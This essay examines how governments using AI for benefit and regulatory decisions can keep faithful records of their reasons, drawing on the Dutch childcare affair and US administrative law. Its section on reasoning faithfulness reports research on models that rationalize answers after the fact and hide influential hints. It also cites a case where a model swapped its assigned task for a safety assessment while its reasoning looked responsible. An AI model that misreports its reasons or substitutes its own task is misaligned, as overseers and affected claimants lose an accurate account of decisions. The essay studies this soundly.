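# Whether democratic institutions can keep track of their own reasoning when AI handles complex decisions

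## What an institution must be able to say about its own decisions

Governments in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to score benefit claims, summarize evidence for officials, draft letters and regulations, and sort public comments. Officials still have the legal power to decide, and the public still expects them to explain their decisions. Whether they can is partly a technical question, because it depends on what anyone can find out about how a model produced its output. It is also an old administrative problem. The two best-known failures so far, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and Australia's Robodebt scheme, involved software far simpler than the language models officials use today.

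"Institutional coherence" here means an institution's ability to answer four questions about a decision:

1. What were the grounds?
2. Did those grounds produce the decision?
3. Who answers for it?
4. Can the institution change its practice deliberately and consistently?

This is a working definition, not an established term of law or political science. An institution can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, officials may state their grounds fluently but be mistaken about whether those grounds affected the decision. A minister may also accept full responsibility for a decision whose reasoning nobody in the ministry can reconstruct.

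An institution can also be coherent and still govern badly. An agency that applies a harsh rule is coherent if it knows that it does so and can name the person who approved the rule. Its critics at least know which rule to challenge and whom to address.

### Accountability and scrutability

The definition draws on two accounts of public responsibility. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word "accountability" had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or agency, and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

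For Bovens, the possibility of consequences is enough, and these need not be formal sanctions. He can therefore include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. Transparency alone does not qualify as accountability, because an agency can publish everything it has without any forum examining it.

The questions about who answers and on what grounds come mostly from Bovens. In his scheme, a forum can test an explanation, but nothing guarantees that the explanation is true. An agency could give its account, take questions and accept a reprimand, and still have been wrong throughout about what drove its decision. That is why there is a separate question about whether the grounds produced the outcome. Bovens also describes accountability as retrospective, meaning that actors account for what they have already done. The definition includes deliberate change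 because an institution that can explain its past decisions may still be unable to steer future ones.

The other account comes from the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, whose *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) uses "scrutability" to mean how well the people who must oversee, contest or take part in government can understand what it does. He distinguishes decisional scrutability, which is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision, from responsibility scrutability, which is whether they can identify the official or institution responsible. In his view, accountability needs both, because nobody can review or sanction an action they cannot understand or attribute, but neither amounts to accountability.

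Scrutability concerns whether outsiders can understand an institution's decisions, while coherence concerns whether the institution itself can. An agency might understand its own decisions well without explaining them to the public. The reverse is harder to imagine, because outsiders who rely on an agency's explanation cannot learn from it what the agency does not know.

### Records and reasons

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop with three stages, based on the work of the political scientists David Easton and Karl Deutsch. In the input stage, citizens send demands and information to institutions by voting, petitioning, suing, commenting on proposed rules or filling in forms. In the processing stage, institutions weigh those inputs through legislative debate, judicial reasoning,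 regulatory analysis and casework. In the feedback stage, institutions communicate the results, and people use what they learn to object, appeal or vote differently next time.

They call the model a simplification, since real institutions often carry out several stages at once. It is useful because it draws attention to how the stages connect. Inputs have to affect processing, and feedback has to be clear enough for someone to correct a mistake. In one of their examples, officials have long treated a well-argued public comment as a rough sign that the writer cared and knew something about the issue. That sign stops working once everyone has AI help with drafting, even if every comment is genuine and none does harm on its own.

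An institution accounts for its decisions largely through a written record and a duty to give reasons. The record preserves the information officials received and what they did with it. The reasons allow a citizen or a judge to dispute the result. Caputo traces how American law developed both at length. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that an agency's action must be judged on the grounds the agency itself invoked in the record, so its lawyers cannot defend a decision with a better reason they thought of afterwards. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set out the basic procedures, including decision on a record. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court examined whether an agency had considered the important aspects of a problem, addressed reasonable alternatives and given adequate reasons for a change of policy.

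According to Caputo, courts in this line of cases came to examine how an agency reasoned and largely stopped asking whether it was correct. That division of labour is sensible for judges who cannot check an atmospheric model, but it assumes that the record shows how the agency actually reasoned.

### A disability claim

An invented case illustrates the four questions. A warehouse worker with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. A scoring system built from past claims rates her claim as unlikely to qualify. A caseworker with a long queue opens the file, sees the rating and confirms it. The agency then sends her a letter, generated by a language model, that denies the benefit on the grounds that the medical evidence does not show she is unable to do seated work.

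The decision letter states grounds, but they may not be what produced the decision. Suppose the claimant's low score came mainly from a nine-month gap in her treatment records, because such gaps happened to coincide with refusals in the past. The caseworker may have thought about seated work, about the gap, or only about the score. The language model received the file and the outcome and composed a reason that fitted both. The real ground could be what lowered the score, what the caseworker thought about, or what the letter states, and the claimant has seen only the last of these. If she gets a new letter from her surgeon about seated work, she may be answering a point that did not affect the decision.

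A tribunal could call the caseworker whose name is on the file to answer for the denial. She can explain her own review, but probably not why the cut-off for "unlikely" is where it is, because a manager or a supplier set it months earlier. A forum in Bovens's sense needs to be able to question that person too, or at least someone obliged to explain the choice for them.

Suppose the ministry decides that gaps in treatment should no longer count against claimants, perhaps because many cannot afford to see a doctor. If caseworkers assessed the claims, the ministry would send them an instruction and train them to follow it. With an AI system, somebody has to find out whether gaps affect the score at all, then have the system changed, then check that the change worked and did not disturb anything else. The ministry's practice can also change without anyone there deciding to change it, when the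 supplier ships an update that alters the scores.

A paper office could fail every one of these tests. Caseworkers had hunches that they did not write down, and offices used template letters long before language models could write them. With an AI chain, the stated reason for a decision can differ from the real one at more points, and fewer people are present at every one of those points.

Governments already use AI close to decisions of this kind. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) lists the use of AI to address backlogs of Employment Insurance recalculations and to identify possible misuse of the Old Age Security pension. In the United States, 17 of the AI uses that the Social Security Administration reported for 2025 support service delivery and benefits processing, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*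 (2026).

### Government was hard to follow before AI

The US limit on fine-particle air pollution is a reason not to idealise how institutions explained their decisions before AI. In its *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the annual limit for fine particles (PM2.5, those up to 2.5 micrometres across) from 12.0 to 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre of air. In an overview of the rule, EPA (2024) said it had considered the scientific evidence, the advice of its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee and nearly 700,000 public comments. According to Caputo, the agency needed three years to change one number and published a 200-page preamble, although the statute asks for a "concise general statement" of basis and purpose.

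Formally, EPA did rather well. It published its grounds at great length under its own name, and a court could review the result. But very few of the people affected could follow the argument, and the published grounds may not fully match the ones EPA acted on. Caputo describes agencies that write in anticipation of lawsuits, documenting their "consideration of relevant factors" defensively and treating clarity as less important. EPA's review also began with an executive order from President Biden to reconsider its predecessors' decision to keep the old limit, and the scientific grounds it listed don't show how much that order influenced the outcome.

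In November 2025, under President Trump, EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the agency's own rule, arguing that it had exceeded its authority and had unreasonably failed to consider costs. The court refused on June 26, 2026, as Utility Dive reported. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) places the request within a broader effort to avoid full notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and answers them. The dispute may not be over, because the West Virginia Attorney General (2026) and others took it to the Supreme Court in late August. EPA changed its position deliberately, but the route it chose would have let it avoid making a new public record on why the 9.0 standard was wrong.

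Caputo sees the air standard as a symptom of what he calls the capability-accountability trap. Capability is government's capacity to process information, coordinate action and carry out solutions at the scale its problems demand. He uses "accountability" more broadly than Bovens does, to cover both democratic control and legality. The trap is that new technology creates problems only expert agencies can handle, but the more expert an agency becomes, the less courts, legislatures and voters can follow what it does.

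Caputo dates the American version to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to deal with the railways. Nearly a century later, as the Supreme Court deliberated over how to read a technical term in the Clean Air Act, Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Each time, the law responded with some mixture of reallocating authority, requiring reasons on a record and forcing disclosure. Each layer made particular decisions easier to review, but their accumulation made the whole system harder to use. Caputo calls the resulting delay, expense and defensive paperwork a "scrutability tax" on government, and he thinks well-funded litigants have learned to exploit it.

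Caputo is interpreting history in support of a proposal, and he acknowledges that he emphasizes technology where others would emphasize party politics and interest groups. His air standard example is vivid, but it is only one rule and may not be typical. Still, his argument matters to anyone worried about AI in government. If overseers struggle because understanding what agencies do takes too much work, then a technology that reads 700,000 comments or 200 pages with little effort could help them as much as the agencies. Caputo expects that it could, provided that agencies using it are given new legal duties, but he says the technology, the politics and the agencies' competence are all uncertain.

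### How much AI governments use

The effect on coherence depends a good deal on the type of software. A scoring system turns a case into a number or a category, usually from patterns in past cases. A language model produces text, such as a summary, a draft or a letter, from text that someone gives it. An agent carries out a series of steps, choosing intermediate goals and acting through other software without a person approving each step.

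The disability claim involves a scoring system and a language model but no agent. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that agents make attribution much harder. The choices that matter move into the design of the system, and no single official can explain how the system resolved the trade-offs. The paper is an opinion essay, and its main example is a hypothetical city. Santoro concedes that public administration has not yet fully adopted such integrated systems.

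The US federal inventory is the most detailed count of government AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) last updated the latest edition, which covers 2025, in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses. Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. OMB directs agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to such systems in the memorandum that governs the label.

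Many federal AI uses are not yet in operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party rebuild of the data, lists 1,040 uses in deployment, 440 in pilots, 1,479 at an earlier stage and 314 that agencies have retired. The rest have no clear stage.

The growth figures also need careful reading. Brookings puts the increase over 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 total. Part of the increase in both figures comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had changed its reporting rather than its activities.

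The inventory also omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use certain common commercial products instead of listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. That is a large omission, given that an OMB official quoted by FedScoop said more than three quarters of the major agencies had deployed a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

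It is also not always clear which uses count as high-impact. Agencies presumed 110 further uses to be high-impact and then decided that they were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. An agency could make that argument about the disability claim, since a caseworker confirmed the score. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether a system is a principal basis, and that it would be easier to draw the line at whether the system is part of the process at all.

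Even among deployed uses that agencies label high-impact, Brookings found that more than 85% lack some of the risk information that OMB requires. By AI Analytics' count, agencies report an established appeal process for 16 of the 445 high-impact uses and give no answer for 317. An appeal process may still exist where the answer is blank, but a claimant could not find that out from the inventory.

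Canada offers a rough comparison. In November 2025 its government published a register of federal AI uses, announced in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register covers 42 institutions and includes systems from early research to working use, but excludes AI built into low-risk commercial products. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems in it, 86% of them for internal use with efficiency as the stated aim. They found plenty of information about what the tools can do but little about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to run them, a combination they call "visibility without contestability". They also warn that attention to language models can distract from older scoring systems that still shape decisions. The government has promised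 a second version by the end of 2026, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026) commits it to a register that includes how each model was trained and what accountability measures are in place.

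## When the stated reason is not what produced the decision

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. An after-the-fact rationale is a plausible reason written after the decision is made, whether or not that reason played any part in the decision. Both can use exactly the same words. In the disability claim, the sentence about seated work would be a faithful explanation if the evidence on seated work led to the denial, but an after-the-fact rationale if the nine-month gap in treatment did.

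A rough way to tell the stated reason from the actual one is to change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changes. Suppose someone fills the gap in the claimant's records and her score rises. They then restore the gap and add a surgeon's letter saying she cannot sit for long, and the score stays at its original level. So the gap affected the score, and her ability to do seated work did not. The test can fail when either of two grounds would have been enough for the decision, because removing just one changes nothing.

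### How a rationale becomes the official ground

The score in the disability claim comes without reasons, so a caseworker or a language model has to add them afterwards in the refusal letter. The agency then stores that letter as its account of why it refused the claim.

None of this requires anyone to lie. The caseworker may sincerely believe that the evidence on seated work is thin, and may well be right. But the appeals officer, the tribunal and the auditor will start from the letter, since it is the only document that gives a reason.

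The ministry will also rely on the stated reason. If 4,000 refusals in a year cite weak evidence on seated work, an official might reasonably conclude that the medical form contains the wrong questions and order a new one. But if gaps in treatment actually led to the refusals, claimants with those gaps would still be refused after doctors started using the new form. The agency would have misled itself as well as the claimants, and its statistics would support the official's mistaken conclusion.

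Nevada has planned something close to this for unemployment benefit appeals. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale discusses the plan in his essay on AI-written justifications, *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A Google cloud service generates a recommendation and a supporting analysis from the hearing transcript and the documents, and a human referee signs or revises the result. The state's employment department expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Five minutes may be enough for referees to check that a draft is coherent, but it is not long to work out what they would have decided without it, however reliably they catch errors.

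Older systems often gave no reasons. Idaho's health and welfare agency commissioned a tool to allocate hours of home care to disabled people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to the law review article *The Automated Administrative State*, the tool drastically cut people's hours without meaningful explanation, and the cuts ended up in court. The recipients could at least see that an explanation was missing. A language model lets an agency provide one with little effort, and a claimant who receives a fluent, relevant-sounding paragraph has less reason to be suspicious.

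The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that people need reasons so that they can judge whether a decision is well-founded or worth contesting, according to the Dutch rule-of-law website Nederland Rechtsstaat. A stated reason that had no bearing on the outcome misleads the person making that judgement and leaves her with less information to base it on.

### Why a language model's account may not be faithful

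The model that writes the disability letter receives the file and the outcome but not the scoring system's calculations, so the letter will mention the gap in treatment only by chance. The agency could do better by giving the model the factors that moved the score, provided the agency can get them from its supplier.

Researchers who build training data sometimes give a model the answer and have it generate reasoning that leads there. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes the risk of misleading explanations that "merely justify precommitted answers".

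The harder case is a single language model that reads the application, makes the decision and explains it. Many current models write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This is somewhat more trustworthy because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps can affect the answer. But the model also does a great deal of calculation for every word, and none of that appears in the text.

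Training doesn't necessarily make a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer. Developers typically reward models for correct answers or for responses that people rate highly, and a model can earn either reward without listing everything that influenced its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarizes concurrent studies. In one, models settled on answers before generating any reasoning. In another, training that rewarded only correct answers reduced the faithfulness of models' reasoning by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held up.

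*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two ways written reasoning can be unfaithful. In post-hoc reasoning, the model constructs steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. A careful reader might catch a spurious chain because it often contains gaps or contradictions, but closer reading doesn't help with post-hoc reasoning, which can be flawless as an argument.

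### What the experiments found

Nobody can directly look up what produced a model's answer, so researchers change the input and check whether the answer and the stated reasons change together.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) ran an influential early experiment of this kind in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed factual questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the other way round, and put each question to 15 models ten times. Answering "no" to both questions in a pair is a contradiction. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors followed a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question.

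The worst model, GPT-4o-mini, produced unfaithful pairs 13.5% of the time, or about 650 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning produced two. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared an Indian river with an Argentine salt flat. When asked whether the river was further south, it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was further south, it often answered no again, arguing that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks acceptable on its own, so an official who saw only one would have no reason to object.

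Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a question may instead change which facts the model recalls, in which case its reasoning would be honest but start from different facts. They think rationalization is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the lean in the model's internal state before it had written anything. They call this evidence preliminary and claim only to have measured behaviour.

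In other experiments, researchers plant a hint and check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges using it. An earlier test of two models found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the method to 12 openly available models and 498 multiple-choice questions, with 41,832 runs in all. Some hints cited the user's supposed belief, and others were in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, how often the written reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

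So unfaithfulness varies between models, and an agency could in principle choose one that scores well. But it should not rely too heavily on the exact scores. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The same study is relevant to which records agencies keep. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their written reasoning but in 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognize the influence and suppress it. A keyword count can't establish that, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an agency that files the finished letter and discards the reasoning keeps the less informative record.

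The closest parallel to a benefits office is an experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models decided loan applications, job applications and university admissions. For each task, another model proposed factors that might matter, such as the applicant's religion or how formally they wrote. The researchers then produced pairs of applications that differed in only one of these factors. They reported a factor if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

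One sentence about religious affiliation changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt insurmountable when refusing one and said good credit outweighed the debt when approving the other. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. A disability claimant who writes informally could be at a disadvantage for the same reason, and the letter explaining the decision would still discuss her back problem rather than her tone.

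These effects are small, and some may have innocent explanations. The gender effects all favoured women and the racial effects all favoured minority applicants, which most people would not expect. According to the paper, other features of the applications may account for the direction of these effects. The paper uses "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or unfair. The loan and admissions files were synthetic, and most of the models date from 2025.

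The method may be too lenient, because it counted a model as having cited an applicant's heritage when the model wrote that the heritage was irrelevant, even if the decision changed with the heritage. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote such disclaimers, which would look reassuring in an agency's file.

The problem persists in newer models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many recent models answer more accurately when they have room for meaningless filler text, which suggests that they do useful calculation without writing it down. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

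*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) reports that in many of its tests, Claude's reasoning looked responsible even though the model had replaced the task it was given with a safety assessment. Readers could detect the substitution only by comparing the reasoning with the original instruction, so an agency that stores outputs without the prompts could not detect it from its records.

None of these experiments used an agency's own cases, so they don't measure how often a government letter gives the wrong reason. They do show that a relevant, well-argued explanation is weak evidence of what influenced the decision, even when the model wrote the explanation before the decision.

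### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The best-documented public case concerns Dutch childcare benefits and did not involve a language model. Parents who use registered childcare can claim a means-tested benefit from the tax authority, which pays it in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, after television reports that organized gangs had been collecting Dutch benefits for people living in Bulgaria, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud.

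For most of the 2010s, the tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out claims for closer checks. According to *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, Cofone's 2026 essay on algorithmic decisions, the model gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality, and sent high-scoring claims to civil servants for review. The civil servants received no information about why the model had assigned the score.

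The Dutch data protection authority's 2020 report described the use of nationality slightly differently, finding that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as one indicator of risk. In 2018, the tax authority also still held records of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it should have deleted in 2014. The regulator concluded that the tax authority's approach was "unlawful, discriminatory and contrary to privacy legislation", in the words of DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

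A reviewer received a claim with a high score, which implied that something was wrong, but no explanation. Anyone who looks hard enough at a year of childcare paperwork will probably find a missing signature or an unpaid invoice. The decision could then accurately cite that problem without explaining why this family's paperwork was examined so closely when a neighbour's was not. A parent could dispute the invoice but not the selection, because neither she nor the official knew what it was based on.

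Cofone writes that officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, gives an estimate of 26,000 people wrongly treated as deliberate frauds and describes many parents driven into financial and emotional destitution.

The model helped decide whom the tax authority checked, but the size of the demands came from the benefits law as the tax authority and the highest administrative court interpreted it. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, she lost the whole year's benefit, even when the shortfall was small. Some parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The court abandoned that interpretation only in October 2019.

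Officials also made it worse without using software. A special anti-fraud team targeted whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to all their customers without evidence against each family. Staff labelled parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from getting a repayment plan. In 2017, one of the tax authority's lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly towards one such group and should compensate them. The authority did not follow her advice, and the public learned of it only in 2020.

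The affair came out slowly, and mostly through people outside the tax authority. Parents and their lawyer complained for years. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published what they could find. When some parents obtained their files in late 2019, officials had blacked out many of the pages.

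*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry's report from December 2020, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament for passing the law and the administrative courts for how they applied it. The government resigned in January 2021, more than seven years after the crackdown began.

How much of this the algorithm caused is still debatable. DutchNews reports that the inquiry found algorithms played a key part. But the anti-fraud team chose some of its targets without the model, and under a more lenient law most of the accusations would have been small corrections. The risk model probably explains who suffered better than it explains how much they suffered. When families asked, the tax authority could not reconstruct why it had suspected each of them, and this is the important fact for coherence.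 In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority said that "very little has changed" since the inquiry and criticized other government bodies for "ill-considered algorithms".

### The Chenery rule and reasons that arrive on time

US law has long guarded against after-the-fact rationales. The *Chenery* case began when the managers of a utility company bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering a plan to reorganize it. The SEC refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company, citing principles judges had laid down about the duties of company managers. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that the precedents didn't support the refusal. The SEC's lawyers argued that the agency's own experience justified the result anyway, but the Court would not consider this argument because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the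 decision.

The case went back to the agency, which reached the same result but this time justified it by its own experience. The Court upheld that decision in 1947, so the managers still lost. The rule is meant to ensure that the body with the power to decide does the reasoning itself and takes responsibility for it, even if the outcome stays the same. Federal courts also apply the rule when they review individual denials of disability benefits.

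*Chenery* excludes reasons given too late, but it does not exclude a reason that was given on time and played no part in the decision. In the disability claim, the language model writes its rationale after the score is produced and before the letter goes out. The rationale therefore enters the record on time and under the agency's name, and a court applying *Chenery* would treat it as the ground of the decision.

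It also relied on the effort of writing reasons. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they had settled on an outcome and changed their minds when they could not justify it on paper. An official drafting a refusal may also find that they cannot justify it. A language model can produce a presentable justification for almost any outcome, so people who use one to draft their reasons lose this chance to notice that the outcome is wrong.

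Courts can occasionally tell that the reason an agency gave at the time of a decision was not the real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation that it was adding a citizenship question to the census to get data for enforcing voting rights law. The evidence showed that the Commerce Secretary had decided to add the question well before that reason appeared, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. But the challengers relied on emails and testimony from outside the official record, which courts allow only on a strong showing of bad faith. A warehouse worker appealing a benefit decision is very unlikely to be able to make that showing.

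A defender of AI-generated reasons could reply that this doesn't matter if the official reads the draft and agrees with it, because judges sign opinions that their clerks wrote and the law treats those opinions as the judges' own. Pasquale disagrees on two grounds. The first is that a clerk has some experience of the world to which they apply legal reasoning, while a language model only predicts text. This seems the weaker argument, because a poor clerk's draft and a good model's draft raise much the same question about the person who signs.

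His other argument is about what the decision-maker must do personally. In an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had to consider submissions about land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, but relied on a summary. The court held that the summary was not enough, because the minister had to know what the submissions said and form his own view of them. By that standard, agreeing with a draft does not count as considering the case.

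US law has no exact equivalent of the Australian duty. Under its leading cases, courts check whether the agency articulated a satisfactory explanation, and AI can write such explanations very well. Pasquale accepts that even the Australian duty is hard to enforce, since it is difficult to tell afterwards whether a decision-maker engaged with the losing side's arguments or had a machine refute them. In Nevada, experts have warned that a court cannot substitute its own judgement for the appeal referee's, so a mistaken finding of fact that the referee approves in haste could become very hard to undo.

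### Unauditable authority

In the "Unauditable Authority" section of their draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue more broadly that AI weakens oversight through three problems. Institutions cannot reliably verify an AI system's explanations. They cannot review decisions one at a time when a system makes millions of them. Trade secrets, contracts and privacy law can keep an oversight body from accessing the model even when the body has the tools to examine it. Each problem might be manageable alone, the group argues, but together they defeat appeals, audits and litigation, which all depend on reconstructing how someone reached a decision.

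Human officials can be opaque too, but one argument for treating AI differently is that institutions have had centuries to develop ways of testing whether a person's stated reasons are the real ones, including cross-examination, sworn testimony and peer review. Nobody can yet test a model's stated reasons by cross-examining it in the same way.

People are often wrong about their own reasons, even when they are trying to be honest. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Cross-examination is good at catching liars, but it is less likely to expose an honest mistake like theirs.

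US courts also use cross-examination less than the argument implies. Since *United States v. Morgan* in 1941, they have generally refused to let agency heads be questioned about how they reached a decision. For most administrative decisions, courts have only the written record to examine.

In some ways a model is easier to test than a caseworker. Arcuschin and colleagues could submit the same loan application twice with one sentence changed, and repeat this with hundreds or thousands of applications for each factor. This wouldn't work with a human official, who would remember the file and wouldn't decide enough comparable cases to reveal a shift of four percentage points. Caputo hopes that advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, may eventually allow verification that was impossible with human administrators, although he calls this the more speculative part of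 his argument.

An agency can't confirm that a model's explanation of its decision is true, but it can often find out through testing that a particular factor changed the outcome and that the explanation left it out. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues themselves recommend this kind of test. The claim that explanations cannot be verified is therefore too strong. Auditors also benefit from having many cases, because a pattern that is invisible in one file may be obvious in a hundred thousand.

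The argument about access is stronger. Testing a model this way requires the model, or at least permission to run cases through it, and the people with the strongest motive to test it rarely have either. The Dutch tax authority could have rerun parents' claims as if they held only Dutch citizenship, but for years it did not, and the parents could not run that test themselves. People disagree about whether the law should require better reasons or regular audits, but if only the agency and its supplier can carry out an audit, claimants have to rely on them to do it.

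Comparing AI with human officials also tends to hide a difference in scale. A caseworker who distrusts people with gaps in their treatment records will treat her own claimants unfairly, but a claimant who appeals may reach a colleague who does not share the prejudice. If the whole agency uses one scoring system with the same bias, it affects every claimant with a gap, and an appeals officer who sees the same score may repeat the unfair treatment.

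## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Most governments that use AI on individual cases have an official sign off on the system's output before they act on it. In the disability claim, that official is the caseworker who confirms the score before the agency sends its refusal. Her confirmation should mean that someone with legal authority looked at the file and agreed with the result. The EU's AI Act will require similar human oversight for high-risk systems.

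It is less certain whether the caseworker adds any judgement of her own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling. A caseworker may distrust the score and confirm it anyway because she has forty files to clear by Friday.

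### Why a signature may add no judgement

The most obvious reason reviewers miss problems is lack of time. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 debt cases a year in which the creditor wants a default judgment, a ruling in its favour because the debtor has not responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages. Law students trained to apply a detailed checklist took 14 minutes. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, but the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. The attorneys had too little time to read the files, and because the study describes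 a manual process, they were probably not deferring to a machine.

A reviewer also needs the reasons for an output, or information from outside the system, to check it against. The caseworker in the disability claim has only the score and the file the system used. If she knew the reasons for the score, she might notice that it depended on the gap in treatment, and if she called the claimant, she might learn why the gap was there. Without either, she can only judge whether a refusal looks reasonable, and it usually will when the medical evidence is thin. The Dutch civil servants who received claims flagged as high-risk without an explanation were in a similar position.

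Some reviewers may notice a mistake and let it through because they have no real power to stop it. For example, an agency might let staff accept a score with one click but require a supervisor's approval to override it. Ibrahim and colleagues say the causes of over-reliance include frictionless interfaces and organizations that treat AI as authoritative, because both suggest to staff that checking is impossible or unnecessary. They are summarizing earlier work and do not measure the size of the effect.

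Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a benefit file is quite different from scanning an image, so these figures don't transfer directly. Still, a caseworker who has confirmed 300 correct scores in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

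### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, and she wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

**e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f**

The first term is the system errors that the reviewer misses (over-reliance), and the second is the errors she adds by overturning correct outputs (under-reliance). The table shows the results for 10,000 cases and a reviewer who catches 65% of errors and overturns 5% of correct outputs. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any agency.

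| | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs the reviewer misses | 350 | 35 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer overturns | 450 | 495 |
| Wrong final decisions | 800 (8%) | 530 (5.3%) |

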